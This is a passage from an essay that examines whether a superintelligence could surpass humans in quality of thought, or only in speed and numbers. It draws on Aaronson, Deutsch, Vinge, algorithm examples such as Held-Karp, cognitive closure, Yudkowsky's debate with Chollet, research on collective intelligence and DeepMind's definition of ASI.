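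Many philosophers answer that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Aaronson would probably agree, since *The Singularity Is Far* describes Searle's denial of machine minds as a philosophical dead end. But this reply doesn't show that we could follow a superior mind in slow motion. Whether Searle or his critics are right, the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, and he could work for a thousand years without learning enough to order a meal. A person who executed an AI's program by hand would be in the same position.

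A defender of Aaronson can reply that people would not watch in this mindless way. They could look for patterns in the steps, name the ones that recur, and ask the AI to explain itself. Students often learn this way, and come to understand ideas they would never have discovered themselves. This works when an idea has an explanation short enough for a human mind to take in. Perhaps most ideas do, but universality doesn't guarantee it. A result might rest on thousands of facts that have to be considered together, and someone who broke it into manageable pieces could check each one and still not see why the whole is true.

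Deutsch avoids the difficulty because he never claimed that executing a program amounts to understanding it. But his position has weaker support. Aaronson's ceiling is a mathematical fact about which computations are possible, and nobody has proved anything comparable about explanation. The case for a ceiling on explanation consists of Deutsch's argument that the alternative is like believing in myths, and his guess about a single jump.

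### Knowing which program to run

Universality also does not help with choosing a program. A piano can produce every possible piano sonata, including good ones that nobody has written yet, but that does not help someone who cannot compose. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper could carry out the best possible method for designing a drug, but would first have to know the method.

In principle, a person could find the right program by trying every one in turn, but this would be hopeless at any physically possible speed. Even at a length of 1,000 binary digits, only as much text as a fairly short sentence, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible strings. If an AI gave them the right program, they could run it, but the AI would already have done the difficult part.

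Deutsch would object that people don't search blindly. They notice a problem, guess at an explanation and criticise the guess, and this lets them find good ideas among an enormous number of bad ones. Something like this surely happens, but he also writes, in the same article on the Oxford Martin School's website, that no brain on Earth is close to knowing how brains do it. If we don't know how people come up with good guesses, we can't be confident that no mind could be systematically better at it. A mind that usually made a good guess on the third attempt, where the best of us needed a billion, would have no wider repertoire than we have, but it would be hard to describe its advantage as speed or memory.

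### In principle and in a lifetime

The arguments do show that if a mind is a computer, a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation an AI could. A person with a complete record of the AI's workings could also check any step.

Very little follows from that about what a person could do in a lifetime. Aaronson's own example is a mind like ours that runs ten thousand times faster. Replaying one hour of its thought at our pace would take nearly 14 months. If someone began following its history on 1 January, by the end of the year they would have reached about 53 minutes past midnight on the first day, and the mind would be almost a year ahead of them.

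A brain with 100 billion neurons, each updated 200 times a second, performs 20 trillion updates a second. A clerk doing one update a second by hand, without sleeping, would need more than 600,000 years to work through one second of thought.

In the comments under his 2008 post, Aaronson suggested that proving the Riemann hypothesis in a second or less would be a reasonably clear sign of greater-than-human intelligence. A commenter, William Newman, considered this bar much higher than necessary. He thought machines only ten or a hundred times better and faster than people at designing AI would be enough to justify talk of a singularity. His point holds whether or not the machines' advantage is one of quality, and people living alongside them might never be able to tell which it was.

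### Where Aaronson and Deutsch stand in 2026

In 2008, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he says that the singularity seems to have already started and that he was wrong about how important AI would be.

It is unclear whether he has given up the idea of a ceiling. In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he listed the possibility that AI would "become to us as we are to chimpanzees", which is close to the comparison with dogs that he had resisted in 2008. But he was listing scenarios that intelligent people take seriously, and was mainly concerned with how such an AI might treat us.

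Aaronson's posts from 2026 fit either reading. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, written in May, he wondered whether mathematicians would be left with, at most, choosing questions and understanding AI's answers. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, written the same day, Aaronson said that people would probably need years to reconstruct the ideas because human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds". This explanation still relies on speed, and it assumes that they will eventually succeed.

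Deutsch had not changed his view by late 2025. The summary of an earlier talk, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that AGIs are people. In a public conversation, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He emphasised the choice of problem, because he thinks that human thinking is primarily a matter of choosing one's motivations. He does not seem to have said publicly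 whether the AI results of 2026 have changed his mind.

If GPT-8 passed Altman's test, Deutsch would consider it a person, and so our equal in what it could explain. A discovery that an AI explained to us could not be evidence against his view, because our understanding it would show that it had been within our reach. The evidence would have to be an idea that people still could not understand after every effort to teach them, and Deutsch could always reply that they needed more time.

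## The view that quality is what speed cannot supply

Whenever people failed to understand an idea, Deutsch could answer that they needed more time. That answer looks hopeless for some minds, such as a dog's. A dog's mind running at a million times its normal speed would live through a thousand years in about nine hours. Vinge asked whether all that dog life would "add up to any human insight", and he plainly expected that it would not.

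The world's dogs, perhaps 700 million of them, together live a thousand years every 45 seconds, and none has proved a theorem. But they live those years in separate lives of ten or fifteen years each, and a dog can't write down what it has learned for its puppies. Vinge's sped-up dog would keep its memories for the whole thousand years, so it has a better chance than they do.

Vinge gave a reason for pessimism in a passage about immortality, where he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows would look more like a "repeating tape loop" than a person after a few thousand years. Speeding up such a mind only makes the repetition start sooner. He expected a merely fast mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for a mind running at a million times human speed.

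The example assumes that the dog's mind keeps its present design. Vinge attributed the dog's limits to its wiring. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the conference version of his essay, adds in brackets that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" before being speeded up might be a different matter.

He also assumed that we compare to some better mind roughly as a dog compares to us. Aaronson and Deutsch deny this because they think people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not. The dog example makes it very plausible that a mind can lack something that more time won't supply, but it can't settle this dispute because dogs are below the threshold. Anyone who thinks we lack something like this too has to say what a mind that can already read, write and follow rules might still be missing, and one candidate is a better method.

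### What a better method is worth

The travelling salesman problem, Deutsch's example of the limits on our speed and memory, can also show how much the method matters. The obvious way to find the shortest round trip is to try every order of visiting the cities. With n cities there are n! orders, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For 15 cities that is about 1.3 trillion, which a computer trying a billion orders a second would finish in about 22 minutes.

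In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a better method. Suppose the salesman has left home and visited ten cities, ending in Vienna. He could have visited the other nine in 362,880 different orders. The best way to finish the trip depends only on which cities he has visited and where he is now, so the method can discard all but the shortest of those orders. It starts with small groups of cities and works up to larger ones, storing the length of the shortest route for each group and each city he might have reached last. There are about 2ⁿ groups, n possible last cities, and up to n candidates for the city before that, so the method takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps.

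Give both methods a budget of 15! steps, counting every step as equal. Trying every order handles 15 cities, and Held and Karp's method handles 30. Now make the computer a million times faster:

| Method | Cities within 15! steps | Cities on a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every order | 15 | 19 |
| Held–Karp | 30 | 48 |

The extra speed adds only four cities to the first method because the sixteenth city multiplies the work by 16, the seventeenth by 17, and so on. Four more cities multiply the work by about 93,000, and a fifth would bring that to 1.9 million. To reach 30 cities by trying every order, the machine would have to be about 200 billion billion times faster.

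The same faster machine also helps the better method more, letting it handle 18 more cities. But its advantage doesn't show on small problems. With seven cities, trying every order takes 5,040 steps and Held and Karp's method takes 6,272, so somebody who compared the two on short lists would choose the wrong one.

Someone who thinks quality is only speed and memory could fairly reply that part of the better method's gain comes from memory. For 30 cities, it needs about 32 billion stored lengths if it discards nothing, while trying every order needs almost no memory. But giving the same memory to a machine that tries every order would not help, because that method has no use for it.

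### Gains that more effort can and cannot match

The reading-group member who contrasted the smooth effect of speed with the sudden effect of quality, in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, used a similar example. The problem was to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best split is very hard for large networks, so people settle for one that comes within some percentage of the best.

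A simple method guarantees a split at least half as good as the best one. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees about 88%. People who needed to be sure of coming within 15% of the best split could now handle large networks that had been out of reach, while people content with half gained nothing. A faster computer would have sped up the work of both groups by the same factor.

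Speed or money can replace some improvements in method. Another member of the group gave the example of a clinical trial with a cleverer design, which reaches a reliable answer with fewer patients. A trial with the old design can be just as reliable if it recruits more people, so the better design is worth a fixed multiple of effort. In the travelling salesman problem, the multiple grows with the number of cities, and no fixed increase in speed keeps up. The view that speed cannot supply quality is most convincing for problems like this one.

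Better methods also have limits. Mathematicians have shown that no fast method can guarantee more than about 94% of the best split unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this belief against Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. That argument depends on an "extendible" method, one that people or machines could keep improving to produce ever more intelligent systems. McDermott took this to mean that each improved program must quickly solve every problem of a given size in one of the hard classes, and concluded that no such method exists if P ≠ NP.

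Muehlhauser (2012) replied that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, which it can do without solving every hard problem quickly. The travelling salesman problem supports him. It belongs to one of McDermott's hard classes, yet in 2006 William Cook and colleagues found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 points in a chip-design problem. Their methods ruled out enormous numbers of routes at once. The methods would not work as well on every possible map, but faster hardware alone could not have taken anyone from 15 cities to 85,900 points.

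### After somebody has found the method

The best reply to the argument from methods is that a superior mind whose advantage is knowing a better method loses that advantage once it explains the method to somebody else. A student can learn Held and Karp's method in one lecture. At 30 cities, the student's laptop would then beat a machine a billion billion times as fast that was still trying every order. After explaining the method, the superior mind might still be better at finding such methods and at holding enough in mind to use them.

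Discovering a method takes much longer than learning it. Mathematicians were discussing the travelling salesman problem by about 1930, some three decades before Held and Karp published their algorithm for it. A mind like ours running ten thousand times faster would live through three decades in 26 hours. If people can find a method at all, a fast enough mind like ours can usually find it too. The argument therefore depends on there being methods that a human-like mind would not find in any amount of time it is likely to have. Examples are hard to give, because anyone who could describe such a method would have found it.

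One member of the reading group imagined a "Dark Lord" who gives a monkey an unlimited computer. The monkey would want bananas but have no idea how to use the computer to get them. The member expected to do better than the monkey, but still not to come up with a really good strategy for changing the world. The example doesn't show how short of ideas humans are.

Machines may also be able to discover methods of thinking in a way that we can't. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a short essay on why human intelligence is not a natural ceiling, points out that people have almost no access to the procedures by which they think, and cannot easily edit them. Even a small trick like the method of loci, in which someone imagines the things to be remembered placed along a familiar route, greatly improves human memory. A program that could inspect and change its own code might make many improvements of this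 sort, and it couldn't teach them to us, because we have no way to install them.

A method can be hard to use even after someone has explained it. Anybody can follow Held and Karp's method because it is a written procedure, but an expert's skill often consists of mental representations that took years of practice to build. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a 1992 list of professions by James Shanteau, who studied expert judgement. According to Shanteau, weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges become reliably good at their work, while clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers mostly do not. Nobody can improve without learning whether their judgements were right. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right.

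This makes expertise slow, though not impossible, to transfer. It also limits a superior mind, which needs feedback too. In a fifteen-year study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting political events far in advance. A superior mind will not forecast such events more accurately if they are unpredictable.

Working memory is a purer case. Grace's sheet of paper can store extra items, but the brain also has to combine them. Suppose it automatically tries every subset of the items it holds, as one of her commenters suggested. Nine items have 512 subsets, and a mind with room for all nine could notice a connection that a person with the same nine facts on paper would miss. If the person already knows which nine facts to write down, they could still go through the 512 subsets one at a time, so the advantage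 is again one of speed. But if they had to choose the nine from a thousand facts, there would be more than 10²¹ possible sets to try.

Proteins are a practical example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape it folds into. No biologist can work out that shape by looking at a long sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program usually can, using tens of millions of numerical settings learned in training. Its designers can explain how they trained it, and anyone can run it, but no one can learn to do what it does the way a student learns Held and Karp's method. People now have a better method to use, but they are no better at the task themselves. Whether this counts as closing the gap depends on whether the machine should be compared with a person using tools or a person working alone.

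### Truths that might be closed to us

Some philosophers go further and suggest that there are truths no human could grasp with any amount of time, teaching or equipment. In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems and mysteries. We don't know the answer to a problem but have some idea what one would look like, while a mystery is beyond what minds like ours can understand. Chomsky's standard example is a rat in a maze. Rats learn many mazes well, but no rat could learn the rule for a maze that requires turning at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). It might memorise the first few turns, but it would get lost in a longer maze. Speeding up the rat's thinking wouldn't help, because it cannot form the idea of a prime number.

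Chomsky thought that humans must have limits of this kind because we are animals with a particular nature. Children learn a language quickly from patchy evidence, and he explained this by an inborn structure that steers them towards some possibilities and away from others. The same structure should make some other things hard or impossible to learn. He suspected that how people freely choose what to say might be a mystery for us.

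In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn made this idea precise. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp it. His main example was the link between the brain and consciousness. Introspection makes us aware of our experiences but not of the brain, and when we examine a brain we see only tissue. The concepts we form to explain what we see, such as atoms and electric charge, describe only more physical things. McGinn concluded that we cannot grasp the property of the brain that produces consciousness, although it is a natural property that another kind of mind might easily understand.

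If McGinn is right, speed is useless here, because a faster mind forms the same concepts sooner. But his argument has met several objections.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot ask what an electron is. We can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and Dennett saw no reason to think that creatures able to understand a question could never understand its answer. This is a good reply to McGinn's own example, but it doesn't apply to truths we couldn't ask about. Those would be the best candidates for closure, and we would have no way of noticing them.

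Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry made a different objection in 2017, distinguishing being unable to picture something from being unable to represent it at all. Nobody can visualise a space of ten dimensions, yet mathematicians prove theorems about such spaces. McGinn's argument requires our concepts to stay close to what we perceive, and modern physics makes that doubtful. But many people who can use the equations of quantum mechanics feel they don't understand what the equations describe. If understanding means more than being able to calculate, part of McGinn's worry remains.

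Claims that something is unknowable also have a poor record. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, scientists were working it out from starlight. Comte was wrong about what evidence we could get, while McGinn's claim is about what concepts we can form, so Comte's error is a reason for caution about McGinn's claim but doesn't refute it.

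Cognitive closure is therefore possible, but nobody has a proven example. The case for quality doesn't need one. If a theory took the best human minds a million years to grasp, it would not be closed to us in McGinn's sense, but a mind that grasped it in a week would still have an enormous advantage. Closure might not favour machines anyway, since an AI that learned its concepts from human writing could share our blind spots.

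### From apes to humans

The most concrete evidence that design matters more than speed comes from human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but he attributed most of the difference in intellect to how the brain works. He reasoned that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner.

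He informally ranked the options as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". Adding minds helps least, making them larger or faster helps more, and designing them better helps most. His remark about chimpanzees is only about numbers and doesn't necessarily apply to speed, because, as he also noted, a fast processor can do the work of many slow ones but often not the reverse. One chimpanzee thinking a million times faster could do things that a million chimpanzees could not. The argument that speed cannot supply quality therefore rests on Vinge's example of the dog, though few people would expect a sped-up chimpanzee to match human thought either.

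Yudkowsky used the evolution of humans from apes as evidence against the position that progress in AI would stall. On that position, most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than the original. Trying every route in the travelling salesman problem scales this way. If finding better designs for minds did too, each step in human evolution should have taken far longer than the one before. Yudkowsky pointed out, in what he admitted was a drastic simplification, that it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection works blindly, by keeping accidental changes that help, so if it could keep finding better brains at a steady pace, engineers might too.

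There is also little reason to think evolution had reached the best possible design when it produced humans. *Plenty of Room Above Us* mentions the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that can pass through a birth canal as accidents that set the level of human intelligence. Bostrom argued that people built a technological civilisation very soon, on an evolutionary scale, after becoming able to, so we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have done it.

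The economist Robin Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky for years, was not persuaded. He wanted forecasts to rest on ideas that had already proved useful in familiar cases, and nobody had measured the gains from a better brain design. He instead made forecasts about large numbers of brain emulations, since we know a good deal about how human workers behave. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague predictions about direction. But he thought the direction was clear, because a theory that ignored design would imply that ten chimpanzees could replace a person.

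AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected more specific objections to the argument from apes. One, from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is that evolution was probably not selecting for the things people are now so good at. If it had been, it could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat worse. If this is right, the jump from ape to human looks sudden mainly because apes had never been under pressure to do science, and it tells us less about how much a small change in design can achieve.

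The other objection, close to Grace's about hunter-gatherers, is that people may owe their success to much better groups, made possible by language, rather than to much better individual minds. A fast chimpanzee would still fall short, because chimpanzee brains lack the ability to learn a language. But if most of our advantage came from becoming able to pool knowledge, we have already had that gain, and a better individual brain might add less than the gap between apes and humans suggests.

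## The view that numbers and organisation matter most

If people owe most of their success to pooling knowledge, the individual brain may be the wrong place to look for intelligence. Some writers think large, well-organised populations solve hard problems using knowledge inherited from earlier generations, and that any one mind adds very little.

### Chollet on civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural network library, took this position in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

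Chollet considered what a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could have achieved. Such a person would probably have grown up with one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. He concluded that most of our intelligence lies in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

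Chollet then applied this to AI. He argued that no single person can build a machine more intelligent than a person, but that billions of people working over thousands of years might. He thought a superhuman AI would likewise be able to contribute to the next AI but not build it alone. On his account it is civilisation that improves itself, and it has long done so at a roughly linear pace because every gain runs into new bottlenecks. For example, as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and end up with narrower fields.

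Yudkowsky's most effective reply was about the board game Go. Players built up their knowledge of it over many generations, and no gifted person could rediscover all of it alone and then beat the professionals. But in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero, starting with only the rules, became far stronger than any human after playing against itself for three days. A single system can therefore sometimes surpass everything civilisation has learned about a problem, and Chollet needs to explain why designing AI is different.

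One possible reason is that a Go program finds out who won as soon as a game ends, so it can learn from millions of games in a few days, while AI researchers have to run experiments that may take weeks. This makes Go a poor guide to how fast an AI could improve AI, but it doesn't rule out that the AI would be faster than civilisation.

Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have the same computers, and guessed that progress might speed up 50 times. Chollet had written that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, which could be true only if the extra speed made almost no difference.

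### Collective brains

The psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016) that innovations come from many people learning from one another, not from a talented few. In a 2016 London School of Economics press release, *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter*, Muthukrishna advised would-be innovators that "it's better to be social rather than smart". *Animal and human innovation*, an overview of research on invention, attributes to Muthukrishna and Henrich the even stronger claim that social learning has driven human IQ as well as inventiveness. If so, some of what looks like better individual thinking is a product of the group.

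The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are one of Henrich's examples. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and the group lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks and bows and arrows. The survivors had the same kind of brains as their parents and badly needed the tools, but they did not reinvent them. About forty years later, Inuit from around Baffin Island reached them and taught them to make these things again.

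A bigger population doesn't always do better. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) models a group in which each person has a limited capacity for learning, *b*, and there are *M* fields of knowledge. A person who learns only one field reaches skill *b*, but has no knowledge in common with specialists in other fields and finds it hard to work with them. A person who learns every field reaches only *b/M* in each. With 10,000 hours of study and 20 fields, that is 500 hours per field.

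In the model, a larger population allows more specialisation but makes coordination harder. A small town may need a general doctor, while New York can support one who treats only part of the kidney. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues add that a New York made up only of kidney specialists wouldn't survive long. Groups can also become too closely connected, because people who keep hearing the same ideas begin to think alike.

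Some researchers think this approach neglects the individual. *Not by transmission alone*, a paper from within the field, criticises most work on cultural evolution for concentrating on how people copy and select ideas, when somebody first has to invent them.

### What isolated bands can tell us

The Polar Inuit also bear on the dispute over whether isolated hunter-gatherers owe their abilities mainly to the individual brain, as Bostrom thought, or to inherited knowledge, as Grace suggested. Their case supports Grace on technology, since they lost their tools when the people who knew how to make them died. It also gives Bostrom some support. The survivors kept their language and could learn to build kayaks as soon as somebody showed them, which no chimpanzee could have done with any number of teachers.

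Grace wondered whether chimpanzees' performance on intellectual tasks might be better evidence. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both solved roughly two-thirds. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children solved about three-quarters and the apes about a third.

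This suggests that the early human advantage lies mainly in learning from other people, though adults may have other advantages that two-year-olds haven't yet developed. If the difference in our brains is largely a talent for absorbing what others know, Bostrom and Henrich are each partly right, because a group can accumulate knowledge only if its members' brains can take it in. AI systems might then gain a great deal from better ways to store and pass on knowledge, even if each one reasoned no better than before.

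### Experiments on small groups

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists experiments that compared groups with individuals, and the groups did better in most of them. In a 1932 experiment, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and somebody other than the proposer had usually rejected them. Much of the benefit seems to come from colleagues catching mistakes. But in a 1952 experiment based on the game of twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

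Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups have something like general intelligence. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a mixture of visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of their two studies a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation. Psychologists infer general intelligence in individuals from the same sort of pattern. The group factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its cleverest member (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and if no one dominated the conversation.

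Other researchers disputed this. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several such studies and found little support for a general factor. They suggested that much of the pattern could have come from groups that weren't trying and so scored badly on everything. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Woolley and several collaborators replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and they found that how groups worked together mattered more than their members' skill.

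The dispute isn't settled. Even a clear result would apply only to small groups who worked together for a few hours, so we could learn little from it about an organisation of 10,000 people.

### Kasparov against the world

In a larger test in 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against anybody who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part. They had a day for each move to discuss it on a public forum, get advice from four young masters and vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

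Yudkowsky concluded that Kasparov's one brain had beaten a crowd with thousands of times as much brain matter, probably because speech is too slow to join many brains into one. He is right that the crowd got very little for its size. But most of the voters were ordinary players who would have lost to Kasparov much sooner if they had played alone, so working together did help them. Kasparov admitted that he had read their forum during the game, so he could see their plans. The voting system also gave a careless guess as much weight as a week of analysis.

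A better system might have used the same people more effectively. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". On this view, a scientific field or a well-run company would be a fairer test of what a collective can do than an online vote.

### Firms, states and science

Companies are superhuman at some things. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains topics in AI and mathematics, gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. It contrasts this with a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. The company could have let its best player choose the moves, but it probably couldn't have played much better than that, and the world champion would have won.

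Business strategy seems more like Go than aircraft design. A commenter on the AI Impacts article pointed out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive. Many investors had known for years that the company was making a mistake, but the company had no good way to use their knowledge.

A company is therefore not superintelligent if superintelligence means exceeding people in virtually all domains. Humanity as a whole is harder to classify. One member of Grace's reading group called it clearly superintelligent relative to any individual, and suggested that Bostrom took little interest in this because his concern was something outside humanity that might suddenly outperform all of it.

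Grace asked why, in that case, organisations haven't already had an intelligence explosion, since the usual argument for one doesn't require the system to be software. She thought the difference would not be hard to explain. Arbital's explanation is that a company consists almost entirely of people and cannot change how they think, whereas an AI might rewrite its own methods.

### Compared with whom?

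Grace thought it strange that Bostrom compared speed superintelligences with one person but collective superintelligences with existing collectives. A program that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person and 10,000 copies of a program that thinks at human speed would each do 10,000 days of human thinking in a day. Under his definitions, the first is a speed superintelligence, but the second isn't a collective superintelligence, because organisations of 10,000 people are common.

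Part of the difference is justified, since only the fast program can speed up work whose steps must be done in order. But on work that can be divided into independent parts, the two are equally capable, and Bostrom's definitions still put them in different categories. His standard for collectives also rises as organisations improve, so a system that qualifies one year might not qualify thirty years later. Grace thought a threshold that changed over time, or differed between kinds of system, would be little help in predicting when something important would happen.

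Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* avoids this problem by using one high standard for every system. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, and it should finish in a tenth of the time or less. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

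These experts may organise themselves in whatever way works best, including by relying on their best member. So the standard for Go is the best player, and for an airliner it is something like an entire company. The AI can be one mind or a million copies, because only its performance counts.

Speed and numbers could help meet this standard by supplying more working hours. If 30,000 experts each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 600 million hours in ten years. An AI instance running around the clock at ten times human speed does the equivalent of 87,600 hours of work a year, so about 7,000 expert-level instances could match that total in one year. To outperform a well-coordinated human group, they would still have to use the time better.

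Nobody can run the test that DeepMind's standard describes. No one will assign 30,000 experts to one problem for a decade with 2010 technology, and real groups are never perfectly coordinated. We would have to compare a system's results with our best guess about what a perfectly coordinated group could achieve under those conditions.

### A population of copies

DeepMind's researchers estimate that better chips, more investment and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten each year. If that continued for a decade, effective computing power would grow by a factor of 10 billion, and for every AI instance developers can run today, they could run more instances than there are people. This is an extrapolation, and larger models or other uses could take up much of the computing power.

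Such a population could organise itself in ways that people can't. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, which is one reason companies need layers of managers. DeepMind's researchers suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. Developers could also train one specialist, copy it as many times as a job required, and halt the copies when it was done.

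In the model by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, these copies would escape much of the trade-off between skill and coordination. An AI model can learn far more fields than a person, so its *b* is very large, and identical copies share all their knowledge. But they also lack the variety that makes combining ideas worthwhile. DeepMind's researchers consider it an open question whether similar instances can gain from working together as a varied human group does. They think groups of AI agents now gain mostly from dividing up the work, not from real specialisation. Experiments with such groups can test this. Similar copies may also make the same mistakes or pick up one another's bad habits.

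### Returns to more researchers

Even in a well-organised population, each new member may add less than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) treated growth from research as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers, so each was about an eighteenth as productive by this measure. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halved every 13 years.

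One explanation is that the easy discoveries come first. A physicist in Grace's reading group who worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, described how quickly experiments on it became harder. The first, which later won a Nobel Prize, needed little more than a sheet of graphene with wires attached. Within about a decade, a publishable experiment needed a stack of several materials, positioned very precisely and kept extremely clean.

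Another member blamed the way science is organised for a fall in significant advances per scientist, which this person put at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Scientists can read only so many papers, and they mostly read those that others have already cited, so much good work goes unnoticed. AI instances that share everything they learn could avoid much of this waste, but they couldn't make an intrinsically hard problem easier.

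Lists of famous advances can't settle whether research problems got harder, because fame depends on attention. Bloom's figures for chips are better evidence, since anyone can count transistors. They suggest that the problems did get harder, although rival companies duplicating one another's research would also have needed more researchers.

Suppose the problems did get harder and the trend continues. Over 42 years, chips went through 21 doublings while the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15% more work than the one before. If a company suddenly had 18 times as many researchers and kept that number, its next doubling would take about six weeks instead of two years, but each one after that would take a little longer. The company would get through 21 doublings in about 13 years instead of 42, and by then each doubling would again take two years.

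A population that keeps growing would not slow down in this way. At DeepMind's estimated rate of tenfold growth a year, an 18-fold increase in artificial researchers would take about 15 months. But their experiments would still take time, and a company with a million chip designers would still have to wait for its factory to be built.

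## The view that there is no single quantity to exceed

We can count researchers and time calculations, so "18 times as many researchers" and "a thousand times faster" have clear meanings. We have no similar unit for how well a mind thinks, and some writers conclude that "smarter than humans" describes nothing in particular. If they are right, this is mainly a problem for quality superintelligence, because we can define speed superintelligence without a scale of intelligence, as a mind that does what ours does but faster.

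### Pinker's gadgets and Aaronson's Einstein

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended this position in two long exchanges with Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. In the first, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A clever basketball strategy for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that suits professional rules may fail under college ones. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that AI would bring "just better and better gadgets".

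Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, but he thought he could give an example. His example was a program that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, and thousands of copies of each. The example combines speed and collective superintelligence. Aaronson explained in the comments that he chose it because a mind better than Einstein's might be impossible, but if a computer can simulate Einstein at all, a faster computer can do it faster.

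Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas. He was on the wrong side of some arguments about quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Most people would not consider a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds instead of years.

Pinker also doubted that speed helps much with science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, much as the number of routes does in the travelling salesman problem. He wrote that progress depends on the "quality of the intelligence, not just its raw speed".

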